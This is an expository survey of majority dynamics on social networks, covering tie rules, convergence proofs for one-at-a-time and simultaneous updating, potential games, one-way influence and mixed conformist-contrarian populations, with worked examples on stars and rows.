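# Majority Dynamics on Social Networks and the Stable Profiles They Reach

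## The model: two preferences, a network and pressure from neighbours

Majority dynamics is a mathematical model of social pressure. Its agents form a network, each agent declares one of two preferences, and an agent switches when most of its neighbours declare the other one. Mathematicians, physicists, economists and computer scientists study it, usually as a simplified picture of how opinions or technologies spread. Much of their work is about where this rule leads. *Reasoning about Consensus when Opinions Diffuse through Majority Dynamics* (Auletta, Ferraioli and Greco, 2018) gives the example of a department choosing between a restaurant and a pizzeria for a social dinner. Each member starts with a preferred choice and switches if most of their friends declare the other.

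### Definitions

The network is a graph, a finite set of agents with links between some pairs of them. Two linked agents are neighbours. Links run both ways and count equally, and no agent is linked to itself.

Every agent declares 0 or 1. Agents may not abstain, which is a restriction because people can often decline to choose. A profile is the list of all declared preferences, so n agents have 2ⁿ possible profiles. An agent is unhappy in a profile if more of its neighbours declare the other preference than declare its own. An agent with d neighbours, of whom a agree with it, is therefore unhappy when a < d/2. Only unhappy agents want to switch. A profile is stable if it has no unhappy agents, which means that every agent agrees with at least half of its neighbours.

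A unanimous profile, in which everyone declares the same preference, is always stable. Other profiles can be stable too. For example, suppose four agents are in a row, each linked to the next, and they declare 0, 0, 1, 1. The agents at the ends agree with their only neighbour, and the two in the middle each have one neighbour who agrees and one who disagrees. No agent has a majority of neighbours who disagree with it, so none changes its declaration and the disagreement persists.

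The middle two stay put because of the tie rule, under which an agent whose neighbours split evenly keeps its own preference. Auletta, Caragiannis and colleagues (2014), in *Minority Becomes Majority in Social Networks*, justify the rule on the grounds that changing has a downside, which an even split gives no reason to accept. Mossel, Neeman and Tamuz (2012), in *Majority Dynamics and Aggregation of Information in Social Networks*, handle ties by adding an agent to its own list of neighbours, or removing it, whenever the list has even length. This has the same effect, because among an even number of other agents the two camps differ by zero or by at least two. The agent's own vote can therefore only decide a tie, in favour of the preference it already declares.

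Breaking ties with a coin toss can change the outcome. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, a coin toss could switch the second agent to 1, and the first would then have to follow. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, treat the coin-tossing version as a separate model and report that it takes exponentially long to settle on some graphs.

Under one-at-a-time updating, a single unhappy agent switches at each step, and the order is not fixed. A result may therefore hold for every order or only for a specially chosen one, and these are very different claims. Random order is a special case in which the next agent is picked by chance. Under simultaneous updating, all agents respond at once to the profile of the previous round.

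### Why an agent would conform

Auletta and colleagues use the example of farmers or physicians choosing between an old technology and a new one, and give the two usual reasons for following the majority of one's neighbours. An agent may suppose that its neighbours know something it doesn't. It may also benefit directly from matching them, for instance because prices fall as more friends make the same choice.

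Social psychologists made a similar distinction much earlier. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called influence informational when a person accepts what others say as evidence about reality, and normative when a person conforms to what others expect. They noted that under normative influence, people may say things they disbelieve. They tried to separate the two experimentally by having New York University students sit behind partitions and match the lengths of lines after seeing what they believed were other students' answers, many of which were deliberately wrong. Fifteen students who had heard that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets made an average of 12.47 errors in the direction of the false answers. Thirteen students who weren't in a group averaged 5.92. The samples are small, but both sets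 of students saw the same false answers, so the extra errors are hard to attribute to informational influence.

The majority rule suits the payoff reason better. In the majority game, an agent's payoff is the number of neighbours who declare the same preference as it does. Switching raises an agent's payoff exactly when the agent is unhappy, so a stable profile is a pure Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

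The rule is a crude way of learning from others. A neighbour's first declaration may be good evidence, but once that neighbour has switched under pressure, its declaration partly repeats what other agents declared, perhaps including the agent now observing it. A careful reasoner would give such a declaration less weight. In *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, Mossel and Tamuz (2014) therefore class majority dynamics as a heuristic model, a type economists defend as describing bounded rationality, and deal separately with agents who reason by probability theory. The rule also does not depend on which preference is better. If the new technology is superior, that can affect the starting profile but not how agents update afterwards.

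### A star with five agents

In one example network, a centre is linked to each of four leaves, and the leaves are not linked to each other. If the centre declares 1 and the leaves declare 0, all five agents are unhappy, because the centre disagrees with all four of its neighbours and each leaf disagrees with its only neighbour, the centre.

If the centre moves first, it switches to 0 and everyone agrees. One move has settled the matter in favour of the original majority.

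If the leaves move first, one switches to 1 and the centre is still unhappy, with three neighbours against it and one for it. If the centre moved at this point, it would go to 0 and that leaf would switch back. But if a second leaf switches first, the centre's neighbours are tied and it no longer wants to move. Only the two remaining leaves are then unhappy, and they can only switch to 1, so all five agents end at 1 even though only the centre started there.

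If all five move together, the centre adopts the leaves' 0 and the leaves adopt the centre's 1. Everyone is unhappy again, so the next round restores the starting profile, and the cycle repeats forever.

The centre can win without a specially chosen order of moves. Suppose each mover is picked at random from the unhappy agents, all equally likely. The first mover is a leaf with probability 4/5 and the second is a leaf with probability 3/4, so the centre wins with probability 3/5. On a star with a thousand leaves, the centre wins if 500 leaves switch before it moves, which happens slightly more than half the time (501/1001). Only the two unanimous profiles are stable on a star, because each leaf must match the centre, and the starting profile alone does not determine which of them the process reaches.

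Most of the theory addresses questions that this example raises. One-at-a-time updating stopped here within four moves, whatever the order. Does it stop on every network, and how many moves can it take? Simultaneous updating fell into a cycle of two rounds. Can longer cycles occur? Other networks, like the row of four, have stable profiles in which both preferences survive. What do those profiles look like? Finally, what determines which preference wins? On the star, position and timing mattered more than how many people held each preference.

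### Where the model came from

Researchers in each discipline tend to date the model by their own literature. Mossel and Tamuz trace it to the 1940s, in biophysics, psychology and combinatorics. In *Majority dynamics on sparse random graphs*, Goel and Sah (2026) cite as early works a 1943 paper on nerve cells by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts and a 1956 paper on balance in social relations by Dorwin Cartwright and Frank Harary. Auletta, Ferraioli and Greco trace the study of opinion diffusion to the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978.

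*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person will. In Granovetter's best-known example, 100 people stand in a square, with one person at each riot threshold from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the riot would stop at one rioter.

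Like Granovetter's model, majority dynamics assumes that people react to how many others have chosen something. But it gives everyone the same threshold, just over half, and counts only neighbours. In Granovetter's basic version, people respond to the whole crowd, though he also considered letting friends count double. He also assumed that people who join a riot never leave it, so participation can only rise, whereas in majority dynamics an agent may switch many times.

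Physicists arrived at the same rule by studying magnets. According to Shirzadi and colleagues, Wilhelm Lenz proposed in 1920 that the tiny magnets inside a material, now called spins, can point only up or down. In 1925 his student Ernst Ising added that only neighbouring spins affect one another and that they tend to align. Heat makes some spins point the opposite way from their neighbours. At zero temperature that noise disappears and each spin follows the local majority, usually with a coin toss at a tie. *Majority dynamics* is now an accepted name for this process, as in *Zero-temperature stochastic Ising model on one-dimensional quasi-transitive graphs* (2026), where each spin updates when its own random clock ticks. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto, 2007) dates the Ising model's first use for opinions to work by Serge Galam and colleagues in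 1982.

When the network is a grid and everyone updates at the same time, majority dynamics is also a cellular automaton, a system of cells that all update together by a fixed rule based on the states of the cells around them.

### Voter models and averaging models

Two similar models can be confused with majority dynamics. In the voter model, which Peter Clifford and Aidan Sudbury introduced in 1973 to describe animals fighting over territory, an agent copies one neighbour picked at random. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 averaging model, each agent holds a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with an average of its neighbours' numbers.

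The star shows how much the three models differ. In both of the other models, Mossel and Tamuz count each agent among its own neighbours, so the centre has five neighbours and each leaf has two, for a total of thirteen. With equal weights, their formula gives a probability of 5/13, about 0.38, that the voter model ends with everyone at 1. Under averaging, the centre drops from 1 to 1/5 in the first round while the leaves rise from 0 to 1/2. The swings then shrink, and all five numbers approach 5/13. The two results match because an agent's chance of declaring 1 in the voter model always equals its number in the averaging model.

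Majority dynamics has no such formula. On the star, it can end with every agent at 0, end with every agent at 1, or never end, depending on when each agent moves. This is because agents respond only to which preference most of their neighbours hold, so an agent with 51 of its 100 neighbours at 1 acts as it would if all 100 were at 1. Mossel and colleagues describe majority dynamics as a natural discrete counterpart of averaging that has "proven to be more resistant to analysis".

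*Asynchronous Majority Dynamics in Preferential Attachment Trees* (2019) points out that the voter and averaging models reach consensus with probability 1 on any connected graph, but majority dynamics may not. For example, the row declaring 0, 0, 1, 1 never reaches consensus. Majority dynamics can therefore help explain lasting disagreement, which the basic voter and averaging models cannot.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

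The proof that one-at-a-time updating always stops covers all graphs, so it settles that question within the model, and no data could overturn it. A worst-case construction shows only that something can happen, given a network, starting preferences and an updating order chosen for the purpose. Probability theorems address how often it happens when the network and starting preferences are drawn in a stated way. Goel and Sah, for example, work with the random graph G(n,p), in which each pair of n agents is linked independently with probability p, and set starting preferences by fair coin tosses. They prove that simultaneous updating then reaches unanimity with probability tending to 1 as n grows, provided that the average number of neighbours grows at least as fast as some fixed power of n. Real friendships do not form independently at random, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.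 Simulations can handle networks for which nobody has a theorem, but they cover only the cases someone has run. Granovetter turned to them after repeated attempts to derive the effect of friendship ties had failed.

People may not follow the rule in practice, and Mossel and Tamuz think models of this family have very limited implications for real life and can serve at most as allegories. Laboratory experiments can test the rule because the experimenter controls who sees whom and sets the reward for conforming, but they usually involve small groups and modest stakes. Field records, such as those on the spread of hybrid seed corn among Iowa farmers, come from real networks and real decisions, but it is hard to tell from them whether neighbours who end up alike conformed to one another or had the same reasons from the start.

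## Why updating one at a time always stops

On the star with five agents, one-at-a-time updating stopped within four moves, whatever the order. On every finite network, the process also reaches a stable profile, from any starting profile and in any order. This is because every switch lowers the disagreement count, which is the number of links whose two ends declare different preferences.

### The proof

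An unhappy agent has *a* neighbours who agree with it and *b* who disagree, where *b* is larger than *a*. When it switches, its *b* disagreeing links become agreeing and its *a* agreeing links become disagreeing. No other agent moves, so every other link stays the same. The disagreement count therefore changes by *a* − *b*. Since *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *b* is larger, the count falls by at least one.

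The count cannot go below zero, so if D links disagree at the start, there can be at most D switches. The process cannot stop while any agent is unhappy, because an unhappy agent can always switch. It therefore ends in a stable profile after at most D switches.

In *Convergence in (Social) Influence Networks*, Frischknecht, Keller and Wattenhofer (2013) use this to derive a limit on the number of switches that depends only on the number of agents. If *k* of the *n* agents declare 1, at most *k*(*n* − *k*) links can connect them to the other agents, and that product is never more than *n*²/4. A hundred agents can therefore make at most 2,500 switches in total. Some networks and update orders need a number of steps proportional to *n*². If every agent has an even number of neighbours, the limit halves, because *a* and *b* then differ by at least two whenever they differ.

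On the star, the centre starts at 1 and the four leaves at 0, so all four links disagree. If the centre moves first, it switches to 0, and the number of disagreeing links drops from 4 to 0 in one step. If the leaves move first, each switch removes one disagreement, and the count goes 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, taking the maximum four steps allowed by the proof. In a mixed order, one leaf switches to 1, then the centre switches to 0, then the leaf switches back, and the count goes 4, 3, 1, 0.

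The argument holds for any order of updates, whether the order is set by a rota, by chance or by an opponent trying to prolong the process. It can't be used to predict which stable profile the process will reach.

The count does not have to reach zero. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, it is 1 because the two middle agents disagree. If either of them switched, the disagreement would only move to the next link. A stable profile is a local minimum of the count, meaning that no single switch can lower it, even if several switches together could. When both preferences remain, graph theorists call the split of the agents an internal partition.

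### The majority game

Game theorists reach the same result using payoffs. In the majority game, an agent earns one unit for each neighbour who agrees with it, and the stable profiles are exactly the pure Nash equilibria.

Majority updating is a form of best response, in which the updating agent makes the choice with the highest payoff given the others' current choices. The tie rule adds some inertia, and ties can occur in equilibrium. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021) defines an equilibrium as *strict* if each agent's choice is its only best response. The row 0, 0, 1, 1 is an equilibrium but not a strict one, because each middle agent would get a payoff of 1 from either choice.

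Unlike many games, the majority game always has a pure Nash equilibrium, since both unanimous profiles are equilibria. Proof is still needed that agents who improve their own payoffs one at a time, without coordination or foresight, always reach an equilibrium. *Coordination Games on Weighted Directed Graphs* (Apt, Simon and Wojtczak, 2019) credits Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley with naming this the finite improvement property, which means that every sequence of individually profitable switches ends.

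*Graphical Potential Games* (Babichenko and Tamuz, 2014) gives two definitions that explain why updating one at a time always stops in the majority game. A game is graphical if each player's payoff depends only on its own choice and those of its neighbours. It is a potential game if there is a single function of the whole profile, called the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes its choice.

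The majority game is both, and its potential is the number of agreeing links. When a player switches, their payoff goes from *a* to *b* and the switch replaces *a* agreeing links with *b* new ones, so the payoff and the potential both rise by *b* − *a*. Economists call such a potential exact because the two changes are equal, not just the same in sign. The number of agreeing links is the total number of links minus the disagreement count, so this is the earlier proof with the sign reversed.

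Every agreeing link gives one unit of payoff to the agent at each end, so the agents' total payoff is twice the potential. When a mover gains *b* − *a*, its neighbours as a group gain the same amount, although the *a* neighbours it no longer agrees with lose one each. Self-interested switching therefore always raises the total, but it can stop before the total reaches its maximum. For example, the four agents in the row 0, 0, 1, 1 have a total payoff of 4, while unanimity would give them 6.

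In the majority game, the potential is a sum with one term for each link. Babichenko and Tamuz prove that the potential of every graphical potential game is a similar sum, with one term for each maximal clique (a group in which everyone is linked to everyone else and no outsider is linked to every member). Each term depends only on the choices made inside its clique. Conversely, any sum of this form is the potential of some graphical game on the network.

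Their proof gives each profile a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power of its potential. If two agents are not linked, neither one's choice affects what the other would gain by switching, so their choices are independent once the choices of all the other agents are fixed. Probabilists call a distribution with this property a Markov random field, and by a theorem of John Hammersley and Peter Clifford, it is a product with one factor per clique. Taking logarithms turns these factors into the terms of the sum.

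### How often one agent can switch

The disagreement count limits the total number of switches to the number of links. The average number of switches per agent is therefore at most half the average number of neighbours. On a large grid, where almost everyone has four neighbours, that is at most two switches per agent. But this limit on the average still allows one agent to switch very often while most of the others rarely switch.

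Babichenko and Tamuz bound how many times each agent can switch, using a method adapted from Tamuz and Tessler's *Majority Dynamics and the Retention of Information* (2013). They pick an agent, give its links weight 1, and give other links weights that shrink with distance from it. If the weights shrink slowly enough, a majority of any agent's links still outweighs the minority. For an agent with three neighbours, for example, any two links outweigh the third as long as each weighs less than twice as much as any other.

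With suitable weights, the total weight of disagreeing links never rises, and it falls by at least one each time the chosen agent switches. So the number of times the chosen agent switches is at most the total weight of all the links. That total stays below a fixed number, no matter how large the network is, if the weights shrink with distance from the chosen agent faster than the number of agents grows.

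A grid meets this condition, because it has at most 4*r* agents at distance *r* from any given agent. The formula of Babichenko and Tamuz then allows each agent 1,800 switches, whether the grid has a hundred agents or a billion. (They print 1,792, which leaves out the term for distance zero.)

Limits of this kind can be much higher than necessary. For a line of agents, the same formula gives 28, yet no agent on a line ever switches more than once. An agent on a line has at most two neighbours, so it switches only if all of them disagree with it. After the switch it agrees with all of them, so it and each of its neighbours have at least one neighbour that agrees with them, which is enough to keep them from switching later.

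Babichenko and Tamuz show that some condition on growth is necessary. Their example is a binary tree, in which each agent has two others below it, so each level is twice the size of the one above. Adjacent levels start with opposite preferences. The top agent switches to match the two below it. Next, those two switch to match the four below them, and the top agent follows. Each new wave of switches starts one level further down and ends at the top. In a tree with 20 levels, which has about a million agents, the top agent switches 19 times, and this number grows without limit as the tree gets deeper.

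Infinite networks also need the weights because the plain disagreement count may be infinite, and lowering it by one leaves it infinite. The process as a whole may never stop. For example, if the agents along an infinite line declare 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, everyone is unhappy, and no finite number of switches can satisfy them all. Babichenko and Tamuz prove that each agent still switches only finitely many times if the weighted total is finite. If the number of neighbours per agent is bounded, it is enough that the number of agents at distance *r* grows more slowly than any exponential, as it does on infinite lines and grids. On an infinite binary tree, the number of levels no longer limits the waves, so the top agent can keep switching forever.

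### Ties, weights and thresholds

The proof works only if every switch lowers the count, and a switch at a tie leaves it unchanged. If tied agents could switch, the second agent in the row 0, 0, 1, 1 could alternate between 1 and 0 forever while the other three did not update. Tamuz and Tessler cite a result by Tessler and Oren Louidor for infinite trees in which every agent has the same even number of neighbours, at least four. On these trees, if coin tosses decide both the starting preferences and the ties, some agents switch infinitely often with probability 1.

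Updating one at a time also stops when links have different weights, provided that each link has the same weight at both ends. Suppose an agent switches when its disagreeing links outweigh its agreeing ones. Each switch then lowers the total weight of disagreeing links. The drop may be less than one, so the earlier limit on the number of steps no longer applies. But the process must still stop, because a network of n agents has only 2ⁿ profiles and the process can't return to an earlier one while the total keeps falling. Adam, Dahleh and Ozdaglar (2012), in *On Threshold Models over Finite Networks*, also allow negative weights, for pairs who would both rather differ. The total can then be negative, but every switch still lowers it.

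Agents can also have different thresholds, which Adam and colleagues derive from payoffs. Suppose agreeing with a neighbour on 0 gives agent *i* a payoff of *q*ᵢ and agreeing on 1 gives it 1 − *q*ᵢ. The agent then prefers 1 when more than a share *q*ᵢ of its neighbours declare 1. Majority rule is the case in which every *q*ᵢ is one half. An agent with a strong liking for 1 has a low *q*ᵢ, so it prefers 1 even when only a small share of its neighbours declare it.

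Their convergence theorems are about simultaneous updating, but a modified count handles the one-at-a-time case. Write θᵢ for agent *i*'s threshold as a number of neighbours, that is, *q*ᵢ times the number it has. Then define

E = (the sum of θᵢ over all agents declaring 1) − (the number of links with 1 at both ends).

If *m* of agent *i*'s neighbours declare 1, switching from 0 to 1 changes E by θᵢ − *m*, and the agent makes this switch only if *m* is larger than θᵢ. Switching from 1 to 0 changes E by *m* − θᵢ, and the agent does so only if *m* is smaller than θᵢ. Every switch therefore lowers E, so the process stops. Under majority rule, E is half the disagreement count. The process would still stop if every tie went to 0, since that rule has the same effect as a slightly higher threshold.

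The argument still holds when some agents never switch, because it concerns only the switches that take place. These agents can affect the final profile, though. If one is stuck at 0 and another at 1, the network can't reach unanimity.

*Network games with heterogeneous players* (Cao, Sánchez and Zhang, 2026) uses such immovable agents to turn other thresholds into majority rule. Take an agent with four neighbours that declares 1 as soon as one of them does. Give it three extra neighbours who always declare 1, and let it follow the majority of all seven. If none of the original four declares 1, the agent sees three 1s and four 0s and declares 0. If one of them does, it sees four 1s and three 0s and declares 1. A proof for majority rule with immovable agents therefore also covers individual thresholds, with enough extra neighbours.

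### One-way influence

So far, we have assumed that if one agent responds to another, the other responds to it too. The proof fails without that symmetry. In an example from Apt and colleagues, agents form a ring and each copies the one before it. Three agents are enough. Y copies X, Z copies Y and X copies Z, with X starting at 1 and the others at 0.

| Who switches | X, Y, Z afterwards | Disagreeing links |
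|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| Y | 1, 1, 0 | 2 |
| X | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Z | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Y | 0, 0, 1 | 2 |
| X | 1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| Z | 1, 0, 0 | 2 |

Every mover is unhappy when it switches, and six switches restore the starting profile, so switching in this order can continue forever. The disagreement count stays at 2 throughout. When Y switches to match X, it ends its disagreement with X but creates one with Z, which does not influence Y. If influence ran both ways, Y would be tied between X and Z at the start and would not switch.

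This restriction matters because many people follow the example of public figures who have never heard of them. One-way influence removes the guarantee that every order of switches stops, but in the table's example a stopping order still exists. In every profile there, two agents are unhappy, and a switch by one of them would produce unanimity. If each mover is picked at random from the two, the process ends with probability 1/2 at each step and takes two switches on average. Apt and colleagues prove that in any network of equally weighted one-way links with two options, some order reaches an equilibrium within 2*n* switches from any start.

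With more than two options, a network may have no pure Nash equilibrium. Apt and colleagues construct an example with nine agents and three options, in which some agents can choose only certain options.

### Conformists and contrarians

Updating can also fail to stop when two agents influence each other but want opposite things. Suppose a conformist, who wants to match, is linked to a contrarian, who wants to differ. The contrarian switches if they agree, and the conformist switches if they disagree. None of their four possible profiles is stable, so updating never stops, whatever the order of moves.

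The process can go on forever only if the population mixes conformists and contrarians. If everyone is a contrarian, each switch raises the disagreement count by at least one, and the count cannot exceed the number of links, so the process stops as before. Ramazi, Riehl and Cao (2016), in *Networks of conforming or nonconforming individuals tend to reach satisfactory decisions*, prove convergence for both unmixed populations, with any network and any thresholds. Their examples of contrarian behaviour include traffic congestion, where drivers avoid crowded roads.

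Cao and colleagues prove that large mixed networks are very unlikely to have a stable profile. They place conformists, contrarians, agents stuck at 0 and agents stuck at 1 at random on a sparse random network, in which the average number of neighbours stays small as the network grows. They then look for a contrarian whose three neighbours are an agent stuck at 0, an agent stuck at 1 and a conformist with no other neighbours. The two stuck agents cancel out, so the contrarian wants to differ from the conformist, while the conformist wants to match the contrarian. One of them therefore always wants to switch. As the network grows, the probability that it contains such a cluster tends to 1.

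A single pair that keeps switching among a million agents is enough to rule out a stable profile, even if everyone else has settled. The lack of a stable profile therefore doesn't imply swings across the whole population. Using an approximation that replaces each agent's surroundings with averages, Cao and colleagues find that lasting oscillations of this kind require more than 2√(*CR*) links between conformists and contrarians, where *C* is the number of links among conformists and *R* the number among contrarians.

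Some mixed networks do have stable profiles. Suppose that at least half of each conformist's neighbours are also conformists. If all the conformists declare 0, they are content whatever the contrarians do. The contrarians' neighbours are then either fixed or contrarian themselves, so the contrarians can settle too, by the same argument as for unmixed populations. However, according to *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals* (2022), mixed populations may fluctuate forever even when an equilibrium exists.

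### Moving in groups

The proof still holds when several unhappy agents switch together, as long as no two of them are linked. Each link then has at most one end that changes, so the reductions in the disagreement count add up. But when linked agents switch together, each may be responding to a preference that the other is abandoning, as on the star when all five agents moved at once. Frischknecht and colleagues point out that someone who can choose which agents update in each round can keep such a star swapping for any number of rounds, and then end the process by letting the centre move alone.

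## What happens when everyone updates at once

When all five agents on the star updated together, they swapped preferences forever, so simultaneous updating doesn't always reach a stable profile. In 1980, Goles and Olivos proved that on any finite network with two-way links, from any starting profile, the process ends either in a stable profile or in a cycle of two profiles. Poljak and Sůra published the same argument in 1983, and Kaaser, Mallmann-Trenn and Natale (2015), in *On the Voting Time of the Deterministic Majority Process*, credit the two pairs with finding it independently.

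Each profile determines the next, and n agents have only 2ⁿ possible profiles, so the process must eventually repeat a profile and then cycle forever. With 20 agents, this argument alone would allow a cycle of about a million profiles, but the theorem limits the cycle to one or two.

### Comparing one round with the next

The disagreement count, which falls with every switch when agents update one at a time, can rise when linked agents switch at the same time. Suppose there are two teams of three, and each agent is linked to everyone on the other team and to nobody on its own. The first team declares 1, 1, 0 and the second declares 0, 0, 1, so five of the nine links disagree. Everyone on the first team sees a majority for 0, and everyone on the second sees a majority for 1. After one round the first team is all 0, the second is all 1, and all nine links disagree. The two teams then swap declarations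 in every later round.

A different count works. Under simultaneous updating, an agent's new preference is a response to its neighbours' old ones, so those are the preferences to compare. Write xᵢ(t) for agent i's preference in round t, and let

M(t) = the number of ordered pairs (i, j) of neighbours with xᵢ(t+1) ≠ xⱼ(t).

Each link contributes two ordered pairs, one in each direction. If we treat j's preference as advice to i, a mismatched pair means that i has not followed it. Kaaser and colleagues call such a pair a bad arrow. In the example with two teams, each of the six agents goes against one neighbour in the first round, so M(0) is 6. In the next round, everyone follows all their neighbours, so M(1) is 0.

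### The proof

Assume for now that every agent has an odd number of neighbours, so that ties cannot occur.

M(t−1) is the number of pairs with xᵢ(t) ≠ xⱼ(t−1). Since links run both ways, (j, i) is a pair whenever (i, j) is, and exchanging the two labels does not change the total. M(t−1) is therefore also the number of pairs with xⱼ(t) ≠ xᵢ(t−1). Both totals can now be added up agent by agent, using the same round of neighbours' preferences:

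- Agent i contributes to M(t) the number of its neighbours whose round-t preference differs from xᵢ(t+1).
- It contributes to M(t−1) the number of its neighbours whose round-t preference differs from xᵢ(t−1).

If agent i declares the same thing in rounds t−1 and t+1, its two contributions are equal. If not, most of its neighbours declared xᵢ(t+1) in round t and the rest declared xᵢ(t−1). Fewer than half of them differ from xᵢ(t+1) and more than half differ from xᵢ(t−1), so its contribution falls by at least one.

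M therefore never rises, and it falls whenever some agent's preference in round t+1 differs from its own preference in round t−1. M is a whole number and cannot go below zero, so it cannot fall in every round. In the first round when it doesn't fall, every agent declares what it declared two rounds earlier. Each profile determines the next, so the process repeats every two rounds from then on. If the two profiles are the same, that profile is stable. Otherwise the process alternates between them.

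### Ties

An agent with an even number of neighbours can face a tie, and then M may stay the same even though the agent's preference has changed over two rounds. We can fix this by linking each such agent to itself, which gives the same behaviour as the tie rule, as we saw with Mossel and colleagues' version of the model. The self-link adds one pair, (i, i), which is mismatched when the agent switches. Exchanging the labels does not change that pair, so the proof still works.

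A row of four agents declaring 1, 0, 1, 1 shows the difference. The two in the middle each have two neighbours, so they get self-links.

| Rounds compared | Earlier profile | Later profile | M without self-links | M with self-links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second agent declares 0 in round 0 and 1 in round 2, so M should fall from the first line to the second. Without self-links, M stays at 1 because that agent's neighbours are tied in round 1. With self-links, M falls from 2 to 1.

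The theorem depends on the tie rule. If agents break ties by tossing a coin, the process can end up moving endlessly among exponentially many profiles, according to *Random Majority Opinion Diffusion* (Zehmakan, 2023).

### Two copies of the network

The theorem also follows from applying the one-at-a-time proof to a larger network. To build this network, we make a first and a second copy of every agent. If i and j are neighbours, we link the first copy of each to the second copy of the other. If i has an even number of neighbours, we also link its two copies to each other. Every link joins a first copy to a second copy.

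The first copies start with the preferences of round 0 and the second copies with those of round 1. When all the first copies update, each adopts the majority preference among its neighbours in round 1, just as its original does in round 2. All the second copies then update in response, which gives them the preferences of round 3, and the two sets continue to take turns. Alternate updating on the doubled network therefore reproduces simultaneous updating on the original.

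The agents that move in each of these steps are not linked to one another. The disagreement count on the doubled network therefore falls whenever anyone switches, as it does on any network when unlinked agents move together, so the doubled network must reach a stable profile. This count equals M, because each disagreeing link joins an agent's preference in one round to a neighbour's preference in the round before. If the first copies then hold profile P and the second copies hold profile Q, the original process alternates between P and Q, and it has settled only if P and Q are the same.

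This also explains why the two teams keep swapping. Doubling their network produces two separate pieces. One contains the first copies of the first team and the second copies of the second team, and it settles on 1. The other contains the remaining copies and settles on 0. Each original agent has one copy in each piece and takes its preference from the two copies in turn, so it alternates between 1 and 0.

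### What the final cycle looks like

Once the process repeats every two rounds, each agent either keeps its preference or switches in every round. Both kinds of agent can occur in the same network. This happens, for example, when a centre is linked to three leaves and to one member of a triangle, and the centre starts at 1 while everyone else starts at 0. The centre and its leaves swap preferences in every round. The triangle stays at 0 because the member linked to the centre always has two of its three neighbours at 0.

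Neither profile in a two-round cycle is stable. Every agent that switches is unhappy both before and after, because the neighbours it tried to match have switched too. The cycle can depend on exact timing. If the centre of the five-agent star misses one round while it is at 1, the leaves switch to 1 and the cycle ends.

A small change in the starting profile can decide whether a group settles. In *Convergence of Opinion Diffusion is PSPACE-Complete*, Chistikov, Lisowski and colleagues (2020) show that when everyone is linked to everyone else, an even split makes every agent switch in every round, while any other split leads to unanimity after one round. Agents in an evenly split group keep switching because they don't count themselves, so each sees one more neighbour on the other side than on its own. A hundred agents split 50–50 therefore never settle, but a 51–49 split becomes unanimous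 after one round.

Maldonado, Montealegre and colleagues (2023), in *Local Certification of Majority Dynamics*, describe simultaneous updating as a series of polls before an election, with each voter adjusting to the previous poll. On the star, the cycle would make support for 1 alternate between one fifth and four fifths, so the winner would depend on when the election was held.

In a two-round cycle, some agents switch infinitely often, so the earlier proof with weighted links, which limited how often one agent can switch, has a counterpart only if we compare every second round. Maldonado and colleagues count how many times an agent's preference differs from what it was two rounds before. On grids, this number stays below a fixed limit however large the grid. If no agent has more than three neighbours, the limit grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, the number of agents. If the maximum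 is four, the limit they prove is proportional to about n^0.71.

### Weights, thresholds and more than two options

Doubling the network extends much of what holds for one-at-a-time updating to simultaneous updating. If links have different weights but each has the same weight in both directions, the total weight of disagreeing links on the doubled network still falls. The argument also works for agents with individual thresholds, using the modified count E from the previous section and a light self-link to settle ties. Goles and Olivos stated their theorem for threshold rules, and Goles and Tchuente later extended it to agents choosing among more than two options.

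The two directions of a link must also have the same sign. Suppose a conformist and a contrarian are linked and both start at 0. With the conformist's state listed first, they cycle through four profiles: (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 0), and back to (0, 0). A population of only contrarians has symmetric influence, with a negative weight on every link, so its cycles are again no longer than two.

### One-way influence

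If influence can run in one direction only, the proof fails at the step that swaps the labels i and j, because (j, i) may not be a pair. Longer cycles then appear. On the ring of three in which each agent copies the one before it, a single 1 travels round the ring and returns to its start after three rounds. Combining rings of different sizes can give much longer cycles. Three separate rings of 3, 5 and 7 agents, each with a single 1, have only 15 agents in total but take 105 rounds to return to their joint starting profile.

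A one-way network always settles if no chain of influence leads back to where it began. The agents that nobody influences never change, those influenced only by them settle after one round, and so on down the network. Chistikov and colleagues show that the number of rounds this takes is at most the number of links in the longest chain.

A network with loops can still settle. Christoff and Grossi (2016), in *Liquid Democracy*, work out exactly when this happens if each agent either copies one other agent or keeps its own preference. They were studying a voting system in which people may hand their vote to someone they trust, who may hand it on again. Every connected part of such a network contains exactly one loop, counting an agent that follows only itself as a loop of one, and all the other agents are on chains leading to that loop. Christoff and Grossi prove that the process settles from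 a given start if and only if no loop contains two agents who disagree. Nobody outside a loop influences its members, so any disagreement on it circulates forever, while a shared preference spreads along the chains to everyone in that part of the network. A network therefore settles from every start only if it has no loop of two or more agents.

Agents with several influencers are harder to deal with. *Opinion Diffusion as Aggregation* (Grandi, 2017) lists some earlier conditions that are sufficient but not necessary for updating to settle. Under one of them, majority updating always settles if no two loops share an agent and every agent on a loop has an even number of influencers. This works because each agent on a loop has exactly one influencer on that loop, which leaves an odd number outside it. Once those outside have settled, a majority of them hold the same preference. If the agent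 declares that preference, the influencer on the loop can at most create a tie, so the agent keeps it. The agent can therefore switch at most once more.

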